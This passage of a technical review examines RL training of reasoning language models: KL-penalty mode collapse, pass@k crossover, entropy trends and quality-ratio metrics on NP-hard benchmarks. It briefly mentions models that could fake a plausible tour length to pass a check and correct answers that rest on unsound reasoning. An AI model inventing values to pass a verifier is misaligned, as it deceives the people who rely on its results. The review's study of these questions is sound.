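where Λ is a constant just above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their base-model ratio. On the three-answer prompt at β = 0.1, the forward penalty leads to 71%, 24% and 6%, while the reverse penalty leaves only 0.007% on the wrong answer. At the same β, the forward penalty therefore preserves more of the wrong answer and no more of the balance between the right ones.

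The forward penalty doesn't make training minimise a forward KL to any fixed target, either. Minimising the forward KL to the optimum of the reverse-penalised objective would mean supervised training on samples from that optimum, which are hard to obtain. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO's usual penalty may estimate the forward KL, although its designers meant to use the reverse. If so, the reverse KL penalty is even less likely to have caused mode collapse in runs that use GRPO's usual penalty.

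### Can the policy represent the optimum?

Dymetman accepts the formula for the optimum but doubts that a language model can reach it. The filtered model's probability for the next token depends on how likely the base model is to finish correctly after that token. To match the filtered model, a policy would have to estimate this likelihood at every branching point of every solution, whereas to repeat one memorised answer it only has to make each successive token likely. Dymetman cites theoretical work showing that for some simple verifiers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered version of its base model.

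If the trained policy cannot match the filtered model, lowering β can favour narrow policies. The objective is P − β KL(π‖π_ref), so at small β a slight gain in P outweighs almost any divergence from the base model. Dymetman presents the resulting collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and illustrates it with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its third token equals its first, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The base model generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third token cannot depend directly on the first.

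At β = 0.2, gradient ascent on the exact objective, starting from the base model, produced a policy with 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, the policy put 97% on 000 alone. Minimising the forward KL to the filtered model gave a bigram policy with much better coverage, but only 39% of its answers were correct.

The bigram restriction explains only part of this collapse. A bigram policy that is always correct can use at most three of the nine sequences, because the middle token has to determine the last one and therefore the first, so the restriction accounts for the loss of six. But a policy that divided its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions would also always be correct, and it would be closer to the base model than one that only produced 000, so it would score higher at every β. Gradient ascent, not the bigram restriction, must therefore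 have caused the final step from three sequences to one. Dymetman reports that, for small β, a policy without this restriction still collapsed when trained from the base model, and that starting from a solution found at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

### The path to the optimum

The softmax calculation from the previous section shows how this can happen. At the start of training the policy equals the base model, so the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. The leading correct answer's advantage over the others therefore starts to grow exactly as it would without a penalty. In the row of the earlier table where 97% of answers are correct and the leader has 93% of those, its advantage over the second answer is still growing under a penalty with β = 0.01, but has begun to shrink back towards three to one with β = 0.1.

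Once wrong answers are nearly gone, the reward stops widening the gap and the penalty shrinks it, but at a rate proportional to β. A policy with a weak penalty may therefore stay far narrower than its optimum for most of a run. This slow correction is consistent with *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, which attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. It also explains how that pressure can exist even though the optimum keeps the base model's balance.

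Training results don't single out the reverse KL either. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame both the reverse penalty and the practice of using no penalty. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. On the test set closest to the training data, pass@16 fell from 75.0% for the base model to 67.7% after GRPO with no KL term, 71.8% with a reverse penalty and 71.6% with a forward one. Both penalties limited the fall by about the same amount. On a second set of queries, the reverse penalty did worse than the forward one, at 80.6% against 85.7%. It also did worse than no penalty on mathematics problems outside the training domain.

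But their forward method changes where the reward applies as well as the direction of the KL. On problems the base model mostly solves, it drops the reward and trains the policy on stored correct answers from the base model. On the other problems, it uses the reward with no penalty. The stored answers are samples from the filtered model, so training on them minimises a forward KL to the target that Dymetman recommends. GX-Chen and colleagues object to forward penalties in a different set-up, where the penalty and the reward act on the same prompt.

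### What each explanation predicts

Suppose researchers train a model on graph-colouring puzzles with 0/1 rewards, then replace the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one without changing the prompts or β. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence* imply that the model should keep more distinct colourings. GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that, at the optimum, the relative probabilities of correct colourings will stay the same and more answers will be wrong. Dymetman expects a benefit from minimising the forward KL to the filtered model, but in the bigram example this came with far more wrong answers.

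Changing β, the weight on the KL penalty, should help further distinguish the explanations. If the policy reaches the optimum, a weaker penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers and only strengthens the preference for answers with higher rewards. If the policy can't represent the optimum, a weaker penalty should leave fewer distinct solutions even after long training. If slow training is the cause, a weaker penalty should also reduce the variety of solutions, but enough further updates or a better starting point should restore it.

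In the KL-regularised objective, multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten. In GRPO, this scaling has no effect because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division also makes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward equal to β times the standard deviation, which is about 0.48β when the policy is right three times in eight and 0.10β when it is right 99% of the time. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts the model almost always gets right.

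Changing the rewards of individual answers would be a more direct test. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding β ln(p_max/p) to the reward of each rarer correct answer, where p is that answer's probability under the base model and p_max is the probability of the most common correct answer. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the second answer would get an extra 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11, and the optimum would then give the two correct answers equal probability. If this evens out a real model's solutions while the reverse KL penalty stays in place, the direction of the KL can't have caused the imbalance.

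## Do trained reasoning models stop finding solutions that their base models found?

Trained language models don't always behave as in the softmax calculation, where training raises the total probability of a correct answer on every prompt and so raises pass@k at every k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. The finding opened a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

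### How the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

With one attempt, the trained model's gain on A outweighs its loss on B. With 256 attempts, both models are sure to solve A, so only the loss on B affects the score. The trained model can still solve B, but it needs 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of doing so.

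Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from Llama-3.1-8B, from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and from public versions of these models that other groups had trained with GRPO. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem (k = 128). Yue and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and kept another 821 for testing.

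| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by 18.1 points over training and pass@256 fell by 5.2. The first 150 steps accounted for 14.9 points of the gain but only 0.8 points of the loss. This timing fits the overtraining account, and it means that a short run may show no loss. Yue and colleagues trained models with three other algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds. These models scored between 69.2% and 69.7% at pass@256 on the held-out problems, slightly above the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, GRPO first raised pass@256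 from 96.2% to 97.2% and then lowered it to 95.4%.

The base and trained models also solve mostly the same problems. On AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American high-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

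Losses at large k should occur mostly on problems like B, which the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated sampling to succeed. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls these boundary prompts and in effect defines them as prompts the base model solves between 0.2% and 10% of the time. Small rollout groups usually miss these rare correct answers, so little restores the success rate once training on other prompts has lowered it. Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on boundary prompts by an average of 39 points over three runs.

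These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper gives 654 lost problems among the boundary prompts but only 201 among all prompts. On both benchmarks, its pass@1 and pass@256 for the base model and one trained model match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although it describes a different training run, so it can't count as an independent replication.

### How much of the crossover is lucky guessing?

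Pass@k on mathematics problems counts correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning behind them. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems with 256 attempts each and 64% with 1,024. A base model that spreads its answers more widely than a trained one also has more chances to hit the right number by luck, which may give it an advantage at large k.

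Wen and colleagues press this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They count an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. They report that RLVR improves on the base model at every k by this count. The result depends on the judge, because base models often write badly formatted answers, and their success rate will be too low if the judge rejects sound but untidy reasoning.

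Yue and colleagues had manually checked whether correct answers came from guessing. For problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they read all the reasoning that led to correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME24, they first removed 12 problems whose answers looked easy to guess. The base model had a sound derivation for five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 problems followed the same pattern as before.

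The curves also crossed in the programming results, which are harder to explain by luck because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a guess. Guessing therefore can't account for the whole crossover, though it may account for much of it on AIME, where the hand check covered only a few problems.

Correct answers from trained models can also rest on poor reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by having a second model predict the answer from the written reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding only the outcome doesn't ensure that a reader could verify the reasoning. A fair comparison at large k would have to apply the same check to the base and trained models.

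### Problems lost and gained after longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer training should reduce these losses, not worsen them. It also argues that earlier studies concentrated on fields such as mathematics, where base models may already have had too much training, and that RLVR runs end too early unless developers control entropy. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. To maintain exploration, they loosened GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a newer one. They reported large gains at high k on puzzles that the base model had struggled with.

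In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the released ProRL model with its starting point, a model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate long reasoning. They gave each model 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 attempts at most of the other problems. The table lists the results on six of their eleven standard tests.

| Test | Both solved | Only the starting model solved | Only the ProRL model solved | Neither solved |
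|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Minerva | 173 | 22 | 0 | 77 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 600 | 26 | 3 | 46 |
| SciBench (science) | 616 | 35 | 10 | 31 |
| LiveBench (programming) | 59 | 17 | 7 | 45 |

Across all eleven tests, the ProRL model lost 135 problems and gained 26. Wu and colleagues call these lost and gained "completions", but each row adds up to the number of problems in the test, so the figures count problems. They don't show whether the model lost some of the solutions to problems it still solves.

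Chance alone would produce some losses and gains. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and two identical copies of it each make 8,192 attempts, exactly one of them would solve the problem 47% of the time. But chance should produce losses and gains in equal numbers, and the losses here are five times as common. The guessing objection also applies to AIME, since random guessing would solve 99.97% of the problems in 8,192 attempts.

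The same study supports part of ProRL's claim. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, the trained model solved nearly every instance of some tasks that the starting model struggled with even after many attempts, such as colouring graphs with 20 vertices. On other tasks, such as counting legs or working out family relationships, the starting model overtook the trained one when given enough attempts.

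A proof by Wu and colleagues does little to rule out such gains. It shows that RLVR can't reach a correct answer to which the base model gives probability zero, because sampling never produces it. But a language model's probabilities are practically never exactly zero, so Wu and colleagues replace zero with a small threshold and bound how likely an answer below it can become in one update. The bound is at least √(2δ), where δ is the largest KL divergence that the policy may have from the base model. Even with δ = 0.0001, the bound would allow an answer's probability to rise from almost zero to 1.4%.

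A model can also learn to solve a puzzle without ever sampling a full solution during training. Suppose the puzzle takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the puzzle about six times in a million, and 16,384 attempts would have only a 9% chance of including a success. If training on shorter puzzles raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the long puzzle 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because the base model could already do each step some of the time but almost never all ten in one attempt.

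The choice of training problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR can't learn from a problem for which no rollout is correct, and that these are the problems that would extend what the model can solve. The first successes have to come from some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems leading up to the hard ones.

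### Does higher reward have to cost entropy?

ProRL's designers worked to preserve entropy because it tends to fall as reward rises. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to this pattern in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In runs without special measures to maintain entropy, they found that performance R follows token entropy H closely:

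R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, a policy with an entropy of 0.6 scores 34%, and one with an entropy of 0.2 scores 46%. At zero entropy the score reaches its maximum, b − a, or 50% here. On this view, a run gains reward by losing entropy, and it stops improving when no entropy is left.

A good fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain, because entropy also falls when a model only stops giving wrong answers, as in the ring puzzle. The relationship also doesn't always hold. Wu and colleagues measured several models' accuracy and entropy before and after RLVR, averaging over five mathematics tests with 32 answers per problem.

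| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Token entropy, before → after | Entropy of final answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| DAPO, 32 billion | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

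The ProRL and DAPO models gained both accuracy and token entropy, which shows that a model can become more accurate without its token predictions becoming more certain. Both recipes include measures against entropy loss, whereas Cui and colleagues fitted their formula to runs without such measures.

Wu and colleagues interpret the fall in the last column as collapse onto fewer solutions. But most of these problems have a single correct answer, so the fall may only reflect fewer wrong answers. The first version of their paper also claims to prove that RLVR can never raise the entropy of the distribution over complete outputs, but a small example contradicts this. If a base model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and each of two correct answers 5% of the time, its entropy is 0.39 nats. If training removes the wrong answer and the model gives each correct answer half the time, the entropy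 rises to 0.69 nats.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the loss of token entropy explains the crossover. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, this raised its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. The narrowing must therefore involve more than a general loss of randomness in choosing tokens.

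### Solutions that the model no longer starts

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an answer at which a model loses alternatives. They used Countdown puzzles because a program can list every valid solution. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear among 320 sampled answers, averaged over puzzles. They also grouped solutions by their first number and operator, which they call the entrance. For example, two ways to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7, which both begin with "4 ×", while other solutions begin with "7 ×" or "5 −".

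They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested saved versions of it on 150 new puzzles. They also used 135 puzzles to test a public series of models trained with GRPO from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
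| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The study's largest reported fall in coverage, 67%, occurred between PPO steps 50 and 275. The base model covered even fewer solutions than the final model, because fewer than 3% of its answers had a valid format. Training first made many solutions available, mostly by teaching the format, and then made most of them rare again. The PPO run therefore doesn't show a trained model losing solutions that its base model regularly produced.

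Coverage also fell on puzzles that the model could still solve. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% while pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7%. The model solved another 33 puzzles at step 50 but not at step 275, and 2,048 attempts at each still produced no solutions. In the 320-sample test, however, the step-275 model never gave a readable final answer to any of these 33, so formatting problems may explain some of the loss.

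A model can miss a solution because it never starts it or because it starts it and makes a mistake. Zhou and Li separate the two by writing the probability of solving a puzzle through a given entrance as

P(choosing the entrance) × P(completing a valid solution from there).

Their first test measures the probability each model assigns to the same 1,530 written solutions. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, the average log-probability fell by 4.50 per token in the opening, up to the first operator, but by only 0.28 per token afterwards. Their claim that the change is 16 times as large at the entrance comes from these figures. However, the opening has far fewer tokens than the rest. Over a whole solution, the opening became about 4,900 times less likely and the rest about 21 times less likely. The opening therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in log-probability, a smaller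 contrast than the per-token figures suggest.

Their second test appends the start of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", to the prompt and measures how often the model completes a valid solution with that entrance. Adding the phrase raised the rate from 1.8% of attempts to 21.2% for the PPO model at step 275, and from 10.4% to 18.8% in the GRPO series. Giving only the first number, or a general cue to try again, had no such effect.

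Part of this increase is automatic, because the phrase supplies the right entrance and the model only has to complete the solution. A correct first step also makes the puzzle easier. Zhou and Li estimate that choosing randomly among the remaining arithmetic paths would succeed 7.0% of the time, so the model does about three times as well as chance. On puzzles with four numbers, it completes only 4.9% of the solutions, against 1.3% by chance. The comparison over time is more informative. With the same entrances supplied, the model succeeded 10.7 percentage points more often at step 275 than at step 50. Training made the model better at completing these solutions, even though it also made the model less likely to start them.

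The most direct evidence that a model can still complete solutions it no longer starts comes from 28 entrances that the model chose at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the step-275 model completed a valid solution in 52.9% of attempts, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. With so few entrances, the difference could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the model had lost the ability to finish these solutions.

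Solutions that were never common are harder to recover. In a larger set of 276 unused entrances, the model completed only 8.7% when given the start. "Unreached" therefore describes solutions the model once used regularly better than it describes all valid solutions. Even when the model once used a solution regularly, it is unlikely to return to the entrance without being given the start. Of 337 entrances absent from 512 samples, 336 were also absent from the next 512.

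If the model mainly avoids certain openings, changing its early choices should recover lost solutions. Zhou and Li mixed the late model's weights in layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50. On 100 puzzles, with 64 samples each, coverage rose from 11.1% to 15.2%, and pass@1 didn't fall. Prompting the model to use a different method added only 1.4 percentage points of coverage.

### Larger models and other training recipes

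Zhou and Li's detailed results come from models with 3 billion parameters, and their PPO run used only one rollout per prompt and no KL penalty. To test whether the pattern extends to larger models, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to GRPO-trained versions from SimpleRL, which also supplied most of the trained mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study. They used six mathematics benchmarks. Since no program can list all derivations of a mathematics answer, they measured the entropy of the first calculation in each answer.

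RLVR lowered this entropy by 30% in the smaller model and by 41% in the larger one. Pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0% in the smaller model and stayed at 77.4% in the larger one. The trained models began their answers in fewer ways but solved about as many problems within 64 attempts. This result covers smaller k than the original crossover claim, and it agrees with the finding that a loss of variety and a loss of solved problems can occur separately.

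One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies a baker made last year, given this year's count and some changes along the way. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The SimpleRL model never did so in 64 attempts and mostly wrote an equation for the unknown number. Both methods are sound and both models solved the problem, so pass@k does not show this difference. Zhou and Li then gave the trained models first calculations that only the base model had used. From these, the trained models completed correct solutions in 85.0% of attempts on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500.

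The Olmo 3 family shows less narrowing. Before RLVR, its 7-billion-parameter model went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, which raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones. During RLVR, pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the entropy of the first calculation, which measures variety in openings, fell by about 10%. The comparison doesn't show why Olmo 3 narrowed less, because it differs from the Qwen models in data, starting point and method. The Olmo 3 measurements also start after supervised fine-tuning, which Karouzos and colleagues found had removed much of the base model's variety in the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length.

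Current evidence suggests that the answer depends on the task and the training. When developers apply RLVR directly to a base model, pass@k on mathematics at large k tends to stay level or fall, and it falls further as training continues. On puzzles that the base model almost never solves, long training with measures to preserve exploration can help the model solve more in practice. Researchers still disagree about how many large-k successes on mathematics reflect sound reasoning, and whether a solution that the base model produces once in thousands of attempts counts as one it already had.

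Scale is the largest gap in the evidence. The largest openly released model in Yue and colleagues' large-k comparisons has 32 billion parameters. A later version of their paper also compares Mistral-Medium-3 with its RL-trained version, Magistral-Medium, a near-frontier model whose size Mistral hasn't disclosed. The ProRL model has 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhou and Li took only 64 samples per problem from their 14-billion-parameter models on most benchmarks. None of these studies clearly combines a large model, prolonged training and thousands of attempts per problem, so the crossover remains largely untested under the conditions in which leading developers now train models.

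## How do success rate and quality ratio score a solution against a heuristic?

Pass@k scores all correct answers equally, so a model can get full marks with a mediocre solution even if it never produces a better one. Optimisation problems such as the travelling salesman problem can expose this, because their many valid answers vary widely in quality and a program can check and measure each one almost instantly.

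Most problems in these tests are NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm finds the best answer to every large instance in a practical time. The tests therefore compare the model with a heuristic, a fast method that finds good answers but not necessarily the best ones.

Xiaozhe Li and co-authors developed this comparison over three papers. *NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced NP-Bench, a text-only test with 100 instances of each of ten problem types. It reported the success rate (SR) and an "Average Ratio" to the heuristic. For their study of mode collapse, Li and colleagues (2026) then built MM-NP-Bench, which adds pictures of the problems and replaces about half of the types. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) republished the NP-Bench scores and added two more models. The mode collapse study and *Forge* both call the second metric the Quality Ratio (QR).

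### Generator, verifier and solver

Each type of problem comes with three programs. One of them, the generator, creates instances of a chosen size. For the travelling salesman problem, the training instances have 10 to 45 cities and the test instances have 45 to 55. The generator often builds an instance around a known answer. For example, a clique problem asks for the largest group of vertices that are all joined to one another. The generator joins up one such group, then adds random edges to the rest of the graph. This guarantees a valid answer, but the random edges can complete a larger clique than the planted one.

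The designers also choose how hard the instances are. In *Forge*, they tested a baseline model on instances of various sizes and picked training settings at which it succeeded 70–90%, 40–70% or 10–40% of the time. Most of the test instances are larger than the training ones. An SR depends on these choices as well as on the model, so SRs from different tests aren't comparable.

The verifier checks the model's answer against every rule of the problem. It needs the complete tour, not just its length, because a model could make up a plausible length. Checking only the final value would also miss other mistakes. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a 2026 survey, describes a case in which a model turned a written problem into a mathematical one and captured only half of its constraints. The result still had the optimal value because the missing constraints happened not to affect it.

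To produce the heuristic's answer for the travelling salesman problem, the solver starts at one city and keeps going to the nearest unvisited one. It repeats this from several starting cities and takes the shortest resulting tour. A local search called 2-opt then removes two links, reconnects the pieces the other way round, and keeps the change if it shortens the tour. The search ends when no change helps or time runs out, so a longer time limit can produce a baseline that is harder to beat.

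### Calculating the two scores

Let V be the value of the model's answer, such as the length of a tour or the size of a clique, and H the value of the heuristic's answer to the same instance. The ratio r for that instance is

r = V / H if larger values are better,

r = H / V if smaller values are better,

r = 0 if the answer is invalid.

SR is the share of instances with a valid answer. QR is the mean of r over all instances, including those with invalid answers.

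Suppose a model attempts four travelling-salesman instances, and the heuristic's tour has length 100 on each. The model's first three tours have lengths 110, 160 and 250, and its fourth answer leaves out a city. Its success rate (SR) is 75% because three of the four answers are valid tours. Dividing the heuristic's length by the model's gives ratios of 0.909, 0.625 and 0.4 for those three, and the invalid answer scores 0. The quality ratio (QR) is the average of the four, 1.934/4, or about 48%.

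If m of n answers are valid, only those m contribute to the sum of the ratios, so

QR = (sum of r) / n = (m / n) × (sum of r) / m = SR × quality among valid solutions.

In the example, quality among valid solutions is 1.934/3, or about 64%, and 75% of that is 48%.

QR therefore depends on SR, and it can rise even if valid solutions get worse on average. If the model's fourth answer becomes a valid tour of length 250, SR rises to 100% and QR to 58%, but the average quality of valid solutions falls from 64% to 58%. Dividing QR by SR gives this average, which shows whether QR rose because solutions got better or because more of them were valid.

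That division can mislead because each model's quality among valid solutions covers only the instances it solved. A model that succeeds only on easy instances may look better than one that also solves hard ones. This problem disappears when every answer is valid. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) reports an SR of 100% on six types of problem for a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters that generates several answers and keeps the best. At an SR of 100%, QR equals quality among valid solutions, and SR can't distinguish the model from any other that is always valid.

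Other researchers measure quality by the optimality gap, the percentage by which the model's answer is worse than the reference. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) reports this gap separately from the share of valid answers. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) subtract the gap from 100%. With a reference tour of length 100, the three measures score the same tours as follows.

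| Model's tour | Ratio r | Optimality gap | 100% minus the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 91% | 10% | 90% |
| 160 | 63% | 60% | 40% |
| 250 | 40% | 150% | −50% |

The measures give nearly the same values for good tours but differ more for bad ones. The ratio never falls below zero, so one terrible tour can't cancel several good ones. But an average ratio can't be converted into an average tour length. A quality of 64% would suggest tours 1.55 times as long as the heuristic's, but the three valid tours in the example average 1.73 times its length.

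### What a ratio of 1 means

A ratio of 1 means only that the model's solution is as good as the heuristic's, and the heuristics vary in strength. The table lists five of the ten heuristics that Li and colleagues use in MM-NP-Bench.

| Task | Baseline | What the baseline guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cut | Stoer-Wagner algorithm | The best possible answer |
| Maximum clique | Bron-Kerbosch algorithm | The best possible answer, if it runs to the end |
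| Vertex cover | 2-approximation | At most twice the smallest possible size |
| Graph colouring | DSATUR, a greedy rule | A valid colouring, possibly with too many colours |
| Travelling salesman | 2-opt local search | A tour that swapping two links can't shorten, if it runs to the end |

The minimum cut problem is to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a graph in two. MM-NP-Bench lists it as one of ten NP-hard tasks, but it isn't NP-hard, and the Stoer-Wagner algorithm solves it exactly in polynomial time. The ratio for this task cannot exceed 1.

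Vertex cover asks for the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. The 2-approximation heuristic repeatedly picks an untouched edge and adds both its endpoints to the set. On a star-shaped graph with one centre and ten outer vertices, it chooses the centre and one outer vertex, although the centre alone touches every edge. A model that chooses only the centre gets a ratio of 2. On an instance where the heuristic's cover is twice the minimum size, a cover 50% larger than the minimum would score 1.33.

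In the published results, some solutions have ratios above 1. On MM-NP-Bench's Constraint tasks (graph colouring, and removing vertices until a graph has no cycles), Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had an SR of 3.0% and a QR of 3.2%, so its valid answers were on average about 7% better than the heuristics'. *Forge* reports an SR of 97.0% and a QR of 97.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on meeting scheduling, although it gives 1 as the ratio's maximum.

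A stronger baseline lowers QR even if the model doesn't change. If a better solver found tours of length 90 in the four-instance example, the same answers would have a QR of 44% instead of 48%. The baseline cancels out of the comparison when two models give valid answers to the same instance. A tour of 110 scores 160/110 ≈ 1.45 times as much as a tour of 160, whatever the length of the heuristic's tour. But a weak baseline raises all the ratios on its task, which gives that task more influence over the ranking when QR is averaged over several tasks.

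The examples in *Forge*'s appendix are another reason to check the baselines. Nine of the ten problem types have a worked example, and four of these examples are wrong. In the knapsack example, where the goal is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit, the "optimal" choice is worth 25, but another allowed choice is worth 26. The set-cover example uses three sets where two are enough. The colouring example gives neighbouring vertices the same colour, and the scheduling example puts one person in two overlapping meetings. These errors don't prove that the software is wrong, and *Forge* reports that its developers checked the verifiers by hand.

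### How much an arbitrary valid answer earns

On some tasks, almost any valid answer would earn a QR of about 50%, so an SR of 100% with a QR of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model has half solved the problem. In NP-Bench's partition task, the model must split about 50 vertices into two equal groups so that the edges between the groups have the smallest total weight. Any equal split is valid. A random split of 50 vertices separates the ends of each edge with probability 25/49, so it cuts about half of the total weight. If the heuristic cuts a quarter of the weight, random splits will have a QR of about 50%.

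Most models scored close to this. OpenAI's o3 had a QR of 51.4% on the task, GPT-4o had 53.0%, and the much weaker Qwen2.5-32B had 51.7%, all with an SR of 100%. Their splits may have been little better than random. Only DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking scored above 56%, with a QR of 77.1%.

The minimum is lower on other tasks. In graph colouring, giving every vertex its own colour is always valid. NP-Bench's test graphs have 32 to 40 vertices, and the generator builds them so that six to eight colours are enough. If the heuristic also needs six to eight colours, giving every vertex its own colour scores between 15% and 25%.

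Li and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct falling back on this sort of answer. It starts with the maximum number of colours, tries to use fewer, and returns to its first answer if that fails. On the Constraint tasks, it has the same success rate as GPT-4o, 12.5%, but its quality ratio is 4.6%, compared with 8.4% for GPT-4o. Among valid solutions, quality is 37% for Qwen and 67% for GPT-4o.

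The heuristic provides a reference point near the top of the quality scale, but there is none at the bottom. Scoring a random or trivial valid answer to every instance would provide one. A QR of 50% is barely better than trivial on a task where trivial answers earn 48%, but much better on one where they earn 5%.

### What the success rate hides on NP-Bench

The NP-Bench scores and most of the models date from 2025, and all of the models now have newer successors. *NP-ENGINE* trained one of them, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on the same ten types of problem. The last column is QR divided by SR.

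| Model | SR | QR | Quality among valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on these tasks | 93.1% | 46.6% | 50% |
| o3 | 91.5% | 76.9% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 88.8% | 79.9% | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 82.3% | 70.7% | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.8% | 64.1% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 36.2% | 58% |
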